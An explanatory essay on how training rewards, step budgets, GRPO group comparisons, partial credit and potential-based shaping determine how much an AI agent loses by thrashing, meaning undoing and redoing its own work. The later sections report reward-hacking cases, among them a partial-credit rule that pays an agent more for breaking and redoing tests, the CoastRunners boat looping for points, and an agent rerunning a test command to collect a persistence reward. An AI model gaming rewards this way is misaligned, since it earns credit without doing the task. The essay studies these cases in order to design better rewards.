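# How much reward an AI agent loses by undoing its own work: step budgets, slack, reversibility and partial credit

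## What thrashing is and how a training reward can notice it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and using each result to choose the next action. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Agents often undo their own work. Some of this is sensible, and some of it is thrashing, which means undoing and redoing work without net progress. Training can discourage thrashing, and the unstable preferences that may cause it, only to the extent that they lower the reward.

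Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that finds dates in text files, and three libraries can do the parsing. The agent prefers library A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. Each swap takes three steps (installing a package, rewriting the calls to it and running the tests), and the last swap takes one more to remove a leftover import. After ten steps the code is the same as it was before, and the agent goes on with the rest of the program.

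An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start state to submission or cutoff. The step budget is the most actions, turns, tokens or time an episode can use before it is cut off, and slack is the budget minus the steps the task would need without waste. If the date program needs 30 steps, a budget of 50 leaves a slack of 20, which is enough for the ten wasted steps, but a budget of 35 leaves a slack of only 5. The score is usually an outcome reward, a single reward at the end of the episode that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The thrashing loss is an episode's expected reward without thrashing minus its expected reward with thrashing. For an agent that otherwise always succeeds, the loss in this example is 0 with a budget of 50 and 1 with a budget of 35.

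### How training compares attempts

Training updates depend on an attempt's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average of comparable attempts, so a score of 1 does not by itself make anything more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way to compute the advantage, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and according to *PlanPO* (2026), recent training methods for agents commonly follow the same pattern. The model attempts one task several times. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Every part of an attempt, good or bad, then gets the same advantage. For instance, the computer-use agents in *SeekJudge* (2026) make eight attempts at each goal, and all the steps in an attempt share one advantage.

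Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the date program and cycles through the libraries in two of them. Under the budget of 35 steps, those two run out of steps and score 0, while the other six score 1. The average is 0.75, so the clean attempts get an advantage of about +0.58 and the thrashing ones about −1.73. For a step that all eight share, such as opening the right file, the six positive advantages and two negative ones cancel out. The swaps occur only in the failed attempts, so the update makes them less likely. Even a crude score for an entire attempt can therefore discourage one bad habit. Under the budget of 50, all eight attempts score 1, every advantage is zero, and the update leaves the swaps as likely as before.

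*DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails before the update. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), where a model learned to solve mathematics problems with tools, this filter removed 60.7% of the groups, so training did not penalise any thrashing in them. Training also can't penalise a habit that appears in all eight attempts, because the group has no clean attempt to compare them with. Selection strength, meaning how hard training pushes down the probability of a behaviour, therefore depends on how often thrashing occurs as well as on the thrashing loss.

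Many groups are mixed for reasons unrelated to libraries. If three clean attempts fail on a time-zone bug and both thrashing attempts happen to pass, the update makes swapping more likely. Over many groups these accidents should cancel out, as long as thrashing is no more common in successes than in failures. But Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajEvolve* that a final score encourages redundant steps in successful attempts because it credits all steps alike. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, successful attempts took an average of 12.61 steps for their GRPO-trained model and 5.15 for a model trained with their own method, which detects and penalises redundant steps. Because this compares two trained models, it can't show whether training with GRPO added the extra steps or merely failed to remove them.

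Some developers train agents without comparing groups of attempts at the same task. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a Linux command-line agent on a single attempt per task, using a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected score. A critic allows credit to vary across an episode, and could in principle reduce the credit for wasted steps as the budget runs down, but only if the waste tends to lower the score.

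### A money pump without a trader

The idea that circular preferences are costly is much older than AI agents. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh rank. A department head who notices this charges him for each switch. In the retelling in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the victim pays $20 three times and ends up $60 poorer with the contract he started with, which he could have kept for free, and the dean is already offering the next switch. Philosophers call such a victim a money pump.

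This money pump works on someone who treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson grants that a victim who foresaw the whole sequence could refuse, and he constructs other money pumps for agents with foresight. People dispute how much these arguments prove about real or future agents.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, recast the argument as one about incentives. An agent that loses things through incoherent preferences has a reason to reform them, and coherent competitors may have an edge over it. The process that produces agents, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may also favour coherent ones. Training is a form of selection, which Grace expected to work much like self-reform but did not think through. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the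 behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page of which Grace is the primary author, allows that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". According to the page, self-reform requires that the agent can detect the incoherence, that the realistic chance of loss is large enough to bother about, that the agent wants to avoid the loss, and that it can change its own preferences. Selection by training requires only that the agent's incoherent attempts score worse than its coherent ones, whether or not the agent notices.

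Nobody profits when a coding agent undoes its own work. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a similar case, in which someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy to nobody's benefit. The driver loses fuel that would still have been worth something at the end of the trip. The agent may lose nothing, because under an outcome reward, steps left over at submission are worth nothing. Wasting ten steps hurts it only if it turns out to need them. Omohundro also remarked that economics and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, and by the same reasoning, training puts pressure only on waste that currently affects the score.

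A cycle that never ends always shows up in the reward. An agent that consistently followed its circular preferences would keep swapping libraries until the cutoff and fail under any step budget. Training should quickly remove this behavior if some of the agent's other attempts succeed. The harder case is an agent that completes the cycle once or twice, then settles on a library and finishes the job.

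### Where the loss can come from

An outcome reward depends on the final state of the work and on whether the agent finished in time. Wasted steps can therefore lower it only by using up the step budget before the agent finishes, by permanently removing good work, or by giving the agent more chances to introduce errors that remain at the end. If the developers also penalize each step, wasted steps lower the reward directly.

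In the worked example, thrashing lowers reward through cutoff, and limits do cause some failures in practice. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. They lifted both kinds of limit together, and an agent can be slow without thrashing, so undone work must account for less than the full gain, perhaps much less. Two design choices weaken the effect of cutoff on reward. Partial credit rewards the share of a task's checks that pass even when the whole task fails, so a half-finished program can still earn something. Masking leaves an episode out of the training update, so masking the episodes that hit the limit removes the penalty for hitting it.

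A training reward can explicitly penalize extra steps even when the agent has plenty left. The usual way is to use a discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. *IterResearch* (2025), a method for research agents, sets this factor at 0.995 and lists repeated searches and circular reasoning among the habits the discount should discourage. Ten wasted steps then multiply the reward by 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95. Wen and colleagues instead subtract an amount proportional to the share of steps that are redundant. In the library cycle, that share would be ten out of forty.

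The group comparison can magnify a 5% penalty. In the earlier example of eight attempts that all pass, suppose the penalty lowers the two thrashing scores from 1 to 0.95. The advantages are then +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if those two attempts had failed, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which is now tiny. This assumes that the six clean attempts are equally long. Real attempts vary in length, which would hide some of the signal. And in a group where some attempts fail outright, a difference of 0.05 nearly disappears beside a difference of 1. A badly designed reward can even favor thrashing. *SeekJudge* scores individual steps as well as the whole attempt, and it averages the step scores because a sum would have given longer attempts more reward.

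Lost work matters when the agent cannot get back to where it was. In a reversible environment, the agent can return to any earlier state within a bounded number of steps. A code repository under version control is nearly reversible, so an agent that goes from library A to C to B and back loses only the ten steps it took. Yang and colleagues stress that the command line in general can have irreversible side effects. If the agent's first swap deletes a hand-tuned settings file that it never saved, returning to library A does not restore the file.

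Each undo and redo is another edit that can go wrong. Gupta and colleagues describe how an agent may intend to replace one occurrence of a function call while its editing software silently changes every match, after which the agent reasons from a mistaken view of the code. If each of the ten wasted steps had a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the agent never catches and that makes the task fail, the agent would lose about 10% of its successes, however much slack it had. The 1% figure is invented, and the real one may well be far lower for an agent that tests carefully after every change.

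### Revision, forgetting and confusion

Returning to an earlier state can be justified. If a test shows that library A cannot read one of the date formats, it makes sense to replace it with C, and to go back to A if C turns out to be worse. In 1955, Davidson and colleagues said they would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about two of the jobs between one choice and the next. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this person, who simply wanted to visit. *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose, and so has good reason to keep travelling between the three.

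Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent is thrashing or backtracking usefully. Gupta and colleagues describe agents that oscillate between candidate fixes, undo and reapply edits, or retract a correct patch, all of which looks like thrashing. They also trace a run in which an agent deliberately reverted its own change, uncovered a second bug by doing so, and then solved the task. A count of undone edits would not distinguish that run from the others. The detour helped, so the loss from it was negative, but training that punished every reversal would punish this one too.

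Even real thrashing can happen without unstable preferences. Within-episode preference stability means ranking the same options the same way throughout one episode, unless new information arrives. The library agent lacks it because its preferences form no ranking. An agent whose favourite library drifted from A to C to B and back would also lack it, and would produce the same ten steps. But an agent with a steady ranking and a bad memory might produce those steps too. When an episode outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software around the model discards or summarises part of the history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes a coding agent that may then forget it had already decided on a fix. Confusion can also cause thrashing, as when an agent misreads the result of an edit and removes a change that was working.

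A penalty on wasted steps applies whichever of these causes is responsible, so it is an imprecise way to stabilise preferences. An agent can avoid much of the penalty by keeping better notes, even if its preferences among libraries remain circular.

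## How step budgets and slack set the loss under pass-or-fail scoring

In the date program, the task always needed exactly 30 steps, so wasting ten steps lost the agent all of its reward under a budget of 35 steps and none under a budget of 50. Real tasks vary in length, and so do attempts at the same task. The thrashing loss is then the probability that an attempt runs out of steps but would have finished without the wasted ones.

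### The chance of crossing the deadline

Let T be the step budget, N the number of useful steps an attempt turns out to need, and k the number of steps the agent wastes. F(n) is the probability that N is at most n. An agent that wastes nothing finishes in time with probability F(T). An agent that wastes k steps finishes only if N + k is at most T, which has probability F(T − k). If finished work always passes and unfinished work scores 0, the thrashing loss is

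F(T) − F(T − k).

The loss from wasting k steps is the probability that an attempt would otherwise finish within the T-step budget with fewer than k steps to spare. Attempts with at least k steps of slack can waste k steps and still finish in time, and attempts that need more than T steps fail anyway. If finished work passes only 70% of the time, however long it took, the loss is 70% of that probability.

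Suppose N follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, so the agent is equally likely to finish at each further step, however long it has already worked. The loss from ten wasted steps is then e^(−T/20) × (e^(10/20) − 1). This is about 0.145 at a budget of 30 steps, 0.032 at 60 and 0.00003 at 200. Every 20 extra steps of budget divide the loss by about 2.7. Doubling the waste to 20 steps multiplies the loss by about 2.6, so 20 more steps of budget are enough to offset it.

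Under a generous budget, the loss depends on the tail of F, meaning how often an attempt needs far more steps than usual, so the mean of N is a poor guide to the loss. The table gives the loss from ten wasted steps for three distributions, each with a mean of 20. In the last row, the chance of needing more than n steps is (1 + n/20)^(−2), which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

| Distribution of useful steps | Budget 30 | Budget 60 | Budget 200 |
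|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 5 | 0.477 | 0.000000001 | practically 0 |
| Exponential | 0.145 | 0.032 | 0.00003 |
| Power-law tail | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.0008 |

At a budget of 30 steps, the bell-shaped distribution gives the largest loss, because nearly half of its attempts need between 20 and 30 steps. At a budget of 200, the power-law loss is 27 times the exponential loss. A tighter budget doesn't always increase the loss. With the bell-shaped distribution and a budget of 10, the loss is only 0.02, because almost every attempt fails with or without the waste.

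### Which assumptions matter

Episode lengths in agent training often have long tails. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, found them in the numbers of turns, messages and tool calls per episode. *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's longest answers to a single mathematics problem could be more than ten times the mean length. But in a tool-use workload that *RL in the Wild* (2025) describes, about 80% of dialogues took three to six turns and none took more than ten. These are all total lengths, including any waste, and *DARTS* found that the tails often consisted of ineffective verbosity. The tail of N, which counts only useful steps, is probably thinner.

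A long tail can also come from mixing tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models still fail after many independent tries. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over problems followed a power law because a few problems were extremely hard. Step counts can behave the same way. The power-law row in the table is exactly what results if N is exponential for each task and the agent's finishing rates vary across tasks according to a gamma distribution. Most of the loss at a budget of 200 then comes from a minority of slow tasks, which need around 100 steps on average, and the agent can undo its own work on the other tasks with little loss of reward.

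Pooled data can't show whether the tail lies within tasks or between them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, similarly proved that a mix of tasks with constant but different risks of failure per minute can produce the same curve of an agent's success rate against human task time as a risk that declines during each task. Some analysts had inferred a declining risk from such curves. Zhao also showed that repeated runs of each task can help tell the two explanations apart. A developer who wants to know F for a particular task would likewise have to run it many times.

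The formula treats k, the number of wasted steps, as fixed, but agents may waste more steps on tasks that already take longer. *Libra* (2026), which describes a system for managing computing resources during agent training, reports that failed tool calls set off loops of diagnosis and retrying that lengthen episodes. Suppose the agent wastes one step for every two useful ones, so that it still wastes ten on average. In the exponential example, the loss at a budget of 30 stays at 0.145, but at 60 it rises from 0.032 to 0.086, and at 200 from 0.00003 to 0.0012. A generous budget therefore reduces the loss less when the agent wastes more steps on longer tasks.

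Slack also depends on the agent. In *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term code maintenance with a limit of 20 turns, weaker models tended to use up their turns with requirements still unmet, while stronger ones finished early. If training halves the mean of N from 20 to 10, the loss at a budget of 60 drops from 0.032 to 0.004. An agent that gets better at its tasks can therefore lose less reward to thrashing even if it thrashes just as much. Training can also reduce slack under a fixed token budget. In the training run that *Libra* describes, average length grew from about 2,500 to about 11,500 tokens, and such growth leaves less of the budget spare whether or not the added tokens are useful.

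An episode can hit the step limit for reasons other than wasted steps. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) found that in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, failures commonly reached the 50-turn limit while successes ended earlier. Some of those failing agents may have been unable to finish even with 500 turns. For them N is effectively infinite, so cutting ten wasted turns would not have increased their reward.

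Finally, the formula assumes that the agent works at the same pace however many steps it has left. An agent that knows it is running out of steps can skip optional checks and submit what it has. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a setup that limited the agent to 120 commands and told it how many it had used. The researchers included the count because, without it, agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. With the count, wasted steps may lower the quality of the agent's work instead of making it fail the whole task. How much that matters depends on whether unfinished or hasty work earns partial credit.

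### From loss to selection strength

Suppose the agent starts swapping libraries with probability q. Its expected reward is then the reward of a clean episode minus qL, where L is the thrashing loss. The model controls q through a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. Raising the logit by a small amount raises q by q(1 − q) times that amount, so the expected gradient on the logit, which gives the direction and strength of the training push, is

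−q(1 − q)L.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for any number of options. Each option's logit changes in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With two options, this reduces to the expression above.

The push is strongest, at 0.25L, when the agent thrashes in half its attempts. It falls to 0.09L when the agent thrashes in one attempt out of ten, and to about 0.01L at one out of a hundred. A small change in the logit also changes the probability less when the behaviour is rare, so thrashing fades more and more slowly. With small, exact updates, getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about nine and a half times as many updates as getting from 10% to 1%. Mei and colleagues proved that the reward still missing under this kind of training shrinks only in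 proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that this rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

The number of updates is also inversely proportional to L. In the exponential example, reducing thrashing by a given amount takes about 4.5 times as many updates with a budget of 60 steps as with 30, and about 4,900 times as many with 200 as with 30.

Real training has to estimate gradients from attempts that also succeed or fail for other reasons. Before the gap in success rates between clean and thrashing attempts was twice its standard error, it would take about 80 attempts of each kind at a budget of 30 steps, 470 at 60, and 550,000 at 200. A long training run could reach the last figure if the same choice came up over and over, but most specific habits of a coding agent surely come up less often.

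Many trainers also add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can stop the decline altogether. For a single choice, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the original odds of thrashing by e^(−L/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. For illustration, if β is 0.01 and an agent originally thrashes in 10% of its attempts, it would end up thrashing in about 0.4% of them at a budget of 60 steps. At a budget of 200, it would still thrash in 9.97%, however long it trained.

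### What comparing groups of attempts changes

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact effect of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation when every score is 0 or 1. If m of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G. The update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its size is proportional to this standard deviation, so it is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do.

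Without division by the standard deviation, the update would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the division doubles the update when four attempts fail and roughly triples it when one does. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a rare loss appears as an occasional failure in a group, so the division can at most roughly triple the resulting update, which is far less than it magnified the earlier 5% penalty.

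Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its attempts get the same score. If each of the G attempts in a group succeeds with probability p, the group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In the exponential example, with groups of eight and an agent that thrashes in a quarter of its attempts, about 9% of groups are silent at a budget of 30, 62% at 60 and 99.96% at 200. Real training sets can lie anywhere in this range. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, using a model's measured success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems. In their small simulated training run, the share of silent groups rose as the simulated model mastered more problems.

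DAPO discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, but at a budget of 200 steps, the trainer in the example would have to run about 2,400 groups to find one with both a success and a failure. Even then, most of the failures would be attempts that needed more than 200 useful steps, so they would provide no evidence about swapping libraries.

When every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from the reward, but a KL penalty still acts. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO on eight problems. Progress stalled once the model solved all of them consistently, and the KL penalty became the dominant influence. On four problems the model could not solve, its answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. Answers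 can therefore become shorter without any reward for brevity, and for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Length can also affect training without affecting the score. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token counts for less in a longer attempt. If a group contains a clean success of 30 steps, a thrashing success of 40 steps and some failures, both successes have the same advantage, but each step of the clean one gets a third more weight, assuming steps of equal length. Fatemi and colleagues derive a similar result: the shorter of two correct answers generally gets stronger reinforcement. This would discourage thrashing a little even where the slack formula gives a loss of zero. Among failures the effect reverses, because a long failure gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*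 (2026) reports that the overall bias is not very significant in GRPO, because successes and failures roughly balance.

Other trainers average over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long attempts more weight. Zhang and colleagues compare a 14-turn success with a 50-turn failure at the same task, where the failure gets 79.5% of the weight. Thrashing until the cutoff then draws a heavier penalty, but so does every sensible step in the failed attempt. Giving each attempt equal weight, and counting its outcome only once, raised final success rates on ALFWorld by 7.0 to 9.4 percentage points with GRPO. Depending on how they weight attempts, two developers with the same step budget and the same loss from thrashing could still apply quite different selection strengths.

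### Charging for steps inside the slack

A trainer who wants wasted steps to lower the reward even when the agent meets the deadline can subtract a fixed penalty for each step. With a penalty of 0.001, ten wasted steps lower the reward by 0.01, whatever the budget. In the exponential example, the cutoff alone lowers the reward by more than this for budgets up to about 83 steps, and by less for larger budgets.

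But the per-step penalty applies to useful steps too. If an agent can give up immediately for a score of 0, then at a penalty of 0.01 per step, a 30-step attempt is worth making only if it has more than a 30% chance of success. A penalty meant to discourage wasted steps can therefore discourage the agent from attempting the task at all. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) proposes a penalty that grows more gently for long answers, to leave room for necessary reasoning on hard problems. The same ten wasted steps would then reduce the reward less in a long episode than in a short one.

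Penalizing steps only in successful attempts creates a subtler problem, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes for reasoning models. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, a clean one in 30 steps and a thrashing one in 40. Their average length is 35, but the group average counts the six failures as zero steps, which lowers it to 8.75. Both successes then look far too long, so the update gives them too little credit. The thrashing success is still penalized for ten more steps than the clean one, so the penalty still discourages thrashing, but it also reduces how strongly the update favors success over failure.

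Discounting instead removes a percentage of the reward. Ten wasted steps remove only 4.9% at the earlier factor of 0.995, but 40% at a factor of 0.95. The percentage applies to the reward left after discounting for the useful steps. In a task that needs 30 useful steps, a factor of 0.95 has already reduced a reward of 1 to 0.21, and the ten wasted steps reduce it by another 0.09. If the task needs 100 useful steps, they reduce it by only 0.002, compared with 0.03 at a factor of 0.995. Under heavy discounting, wasted steps therefore lose a lot of reward in short tasks but almost none in long ones, unless a trainer rescales the scores.

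Language models are rarely trained with discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end of an episode counts the same however long the episode took. Unless such a framework penalizes length in some other way, the slack formula describes most of what its agents lose by wasting time.

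Wasted steps also reduce reward when a new task begins as soon as the last one ends. An agent that earns 1 for each 30-step task collects 0.033 per step. If it wastes ten steps on every task, it collects 0.025, which is 25% less. In general, an agent that wastes k steps on every task of N useful steps loses a share k/(N + k) of its reward, so ten wasted steps lose it 9% in a 100-step task. This happens even if individual tasks have no deadline, because the agent could have spent the wasted steps on the next task. Agents in pass-or-fail training usually get one task per episode and no reward for finishing early. Longer attempts still slow down training, however. Wang and colleagues put the generation of attempts at over 70% of total training time, and in some setups the longest attempt holds up all the others. Developers therefore have a reason to add a penalty for length, but unless they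 do, the agent's reward doesn't reflect the extra time.

### Agents that cannot see the clock

The reward lost to a wasted step changes during an episode. When the date program still needs 30 useful steps, the agent loses no reward by making a three-step swap if 45 steps remain in the budget, but loses all of it if 31 remain. An agent can learn this difference only if it can tell the two situations apart.

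Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in toy grids and simulated robots before language-model agents existed. Many of their agents learned a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation. To an agent that cannot observe the time remaining, timeouts seem random. The apparent risk of a timeout in a given place also depends on the agent's own behaviour. An agent that stays there for an entire episode of T steps experiences a 1/T chance per step that the episode ends there, while one that always leaves at once never sees an episode end there. The agent sometimes learns from a situation with plenty of time left and sometimes from the same one just before the cutoff, so its estimate settles on an average of the two. As a result, it overestimates the reward lost by delaying early in the episode and underestimates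 it near the end.

In one grid test, an agent had three moves to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, with a penalty of 1 for each move and none for standing still. An agent that knew how much time was left headed for the closest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed put. An agent that didn't know always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't arrive, because it had learned to assign some of the goal's value to squares that were too far away. In another test, a car stuck in a queue could wait safely or overtake at some risk of a crash. Only the agent that knew the time left could learn to take more risks as time ran out.

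This leakage affects methods that learn from their own estimates of future reward. Pardo and colleagues note that methods which wait for the actual result of the episode avoid it, and GRPO is one of these. But those methods still can't teach an agent to behave differently early and late if it can't tell how much time has passed. A GRPO-trained agent that is blind to time would have to thrash as often with 45 steps left as with 31, and training would adjust its thrashing in both cases according to the average reward lost. Language-model agents usually have some information about time because they can count the steps in their own history, at least until software summarises or discards part of it. Pardo and colleagues point out that knowing the elapsed time is enough if the limit is always the same. If the limit varies between tasks, the agent has to know the limit too.

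An agent that knows it has 150 spare steps can learn to avoid thrashing only when time is short and keep thrashing otherwise. An agent with only a rough idea of how many steps are left can't tell the two situations apart, so whatever discourages thrashing in one also discourages it in the other. Hiding the step count might therefore discourage thrashing more evenly, but the agent would also lose the ability to hurry when it should.

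Very long step limits make little difference. Pardo and colleagues suggest that agents that can't see how much time is left often do well in practice partly because some limits are so long that the agents hardly ever time out, as in Atari games with a five-minute limit. In the exponential example with a budget of 200, a clean attempt runs out of steps about once in 22,000 tries, and an attempt with ten wasted steps about once in 13,000. An agent would need an enormous amount of practice to learn from these timeouts not to waste steps.

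## How partial credit and reversibility change the loss

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that runs out of steps scores 0 no matter how much of the task it has completed, so it loses no reward by undoing finished work in an attempt that would have failed anyway. With partial credit, undoing that work can lose reward, depending on when the trainer counts the credit.

Suppose the date program has five checks, one for each date format it must read. The agent passes four of them, breaks two while changing libraries, and runs out of steps. Pass-or-fail scoring gives it 0. A trainer who counts the checks that pass at the end gives it 2/5, and one who counts the most checks that passed at any one time gives it 4/5. Now suppose the agent has enough steps left to pass those two checks again. If the trainer adds 1/5 whenever a check goes from failing to passing, and subtracts nothing when it goes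 back to failing, the agent collects 1/5 six times, for a total of 6/5.

| Scoring rule | Passes four, stops | Passes four, undoes two | Passes four, undoes two, redoes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for the final state | 4/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Credit for the best state | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Payment for every pass, no charge for undoing | 4/5 | 4/5 | 6/5 |

In the last row, the thrashing loss of the full cycle is −2/5. The unfinished program outscores a clean and complete one, which earns 5/5, and each further cycle would add another 2/5. Credit for the best state removes the incentive to repeat the cycle, but the agent can then undo its work after reaching that state without losing reward. Only credit for the final state makes the agent lose reward for leaving work undone.

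How much reward an agent loses also depends on which work it undoes. In *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on programming contests, the tests come in a fixed order and only those before the first failure count. Under the linear version of this rule, an agent that passes the first four of five tests would keep a score of 2/5 if it broke the third and fourth, but would get 0 if it broke the first two. The version that *RefineRL* adopts squares the share of tests that count, so falling from four tests to two loses 0.48, while falling from two to none loses 0.16. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) caps the credit for each part of a task at the score of the weakest part it depends on. In one task, building a retail database, a correct summary table earns nothing if the sales table it depends on is wrong. Under such a rule, an agent that reopens an early decision can temporarily lose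 credit for nearly everything it has built since.

### Why a complete cycle adds up to zero

A trainer can pay for progress during the episode without rewarding thrashing, by charging as much for undoing a check as for passing it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, do this by rerunning a task's acceptance checks after every turn. Let Φ(s) be the share of checks that pass in state s. The reward for step t is the change in that share:

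r_t = Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}).

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel (a telescoping sum). The same cancellation happens within any stretch of the episode, so a stretch that ends with as much progress as it began with adds nothing to the total. In the example, the agent earns 4/5, loses 2/5 and earns the 2/5 back, for a total of 4/5.

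In effect, the trainer gives credit for the final state in parts as the agent works. This removes the reward for thrashing but doesn't add a penalty. Hu and colleagues, who use the same kind of reward, point out that two attempts earn the same amount if they reach the same files by different routes. An agent that undoes and redoes its work still loses only steps, and how much reward it loses as a result depends on the step budget.

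Ma and colleagues also give each turn its own credit, based on the reward still to come from that turn onwards. Training depends on how undoing compares with the agent's other options at the same point, so undoing two checks isn't penalized just because that turn gets less credit than the next one. If four checks pass and one remains, an agent gains one check overall whether it goes straight on to finish or first undoes and redoes two checks. Both choices earn the same credit, so on average the update favours neither. Crediting each turn only with its own change in progress would penalize the undoing itself, but it would also penalize useful reversals like the one Gupta and colleagues traced, where an agent reverted its own change and found a second bug.

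Rewarding the level of progress at every turn, rather than the change in progress, would be worse. An agent that sat idle for ten turns with four checks passing would collect 10 × 4/5 = 8. When Hu and colleagues credited turns this way, attempts grew longer and more of them ran out of room before submitting anything. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains more generally that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, while a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate.

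### Agents that went in circles

The telescoping sum is the core of a much older result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what extra reward a trainer can add to guide an agent without changing which behaviour is best. Their answer was to choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. They also proved that any other extra reward for moving between states may change the best behaviour, unless the trainer knows something more about the environment.

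Under discounting, leaving out the γ would let an agent gain reward by making progress and then undoing it. Suppose an agent gains 2/5 and loses it ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.995, the loss weighs slightly less than the gain, so the agent ends up about 0.02 ahead. Multiplying the new state's potential by γ subtracts a little reward for every step the agent holds on to the gain, and these subtractions cancel the 0.02 exactly. Some single steps in a cycle can still earn a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. But the extra rewards have the same discounted sum whatever the agent does, so it can't gain by looping.

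Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of the wrong form. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

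Klassen reduces the problem to a short path where every move subtracts 1 point, each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. Moving forward and then back gains the agent 1 point overall, so it scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each move away from the goal also subtracts an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

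A similar loop occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the boat in *Specification gaming* to show how an extra reward that is not based on a potential can change the best behaviour. If the game had taken points back whenever a target reappeared, a lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing.

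Trainers of language-model agents can still make this mistake. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward, partly judged by another model, for repeated attempts to fix and retry. An agent could collect it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy was a set of automatic checks for patterns such as consecutive repetition. Each check can only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain any from the checks. Rewarding persistence carries the same risk as rewarding every pass, because an agent can always create something to fix by breaking its own work.

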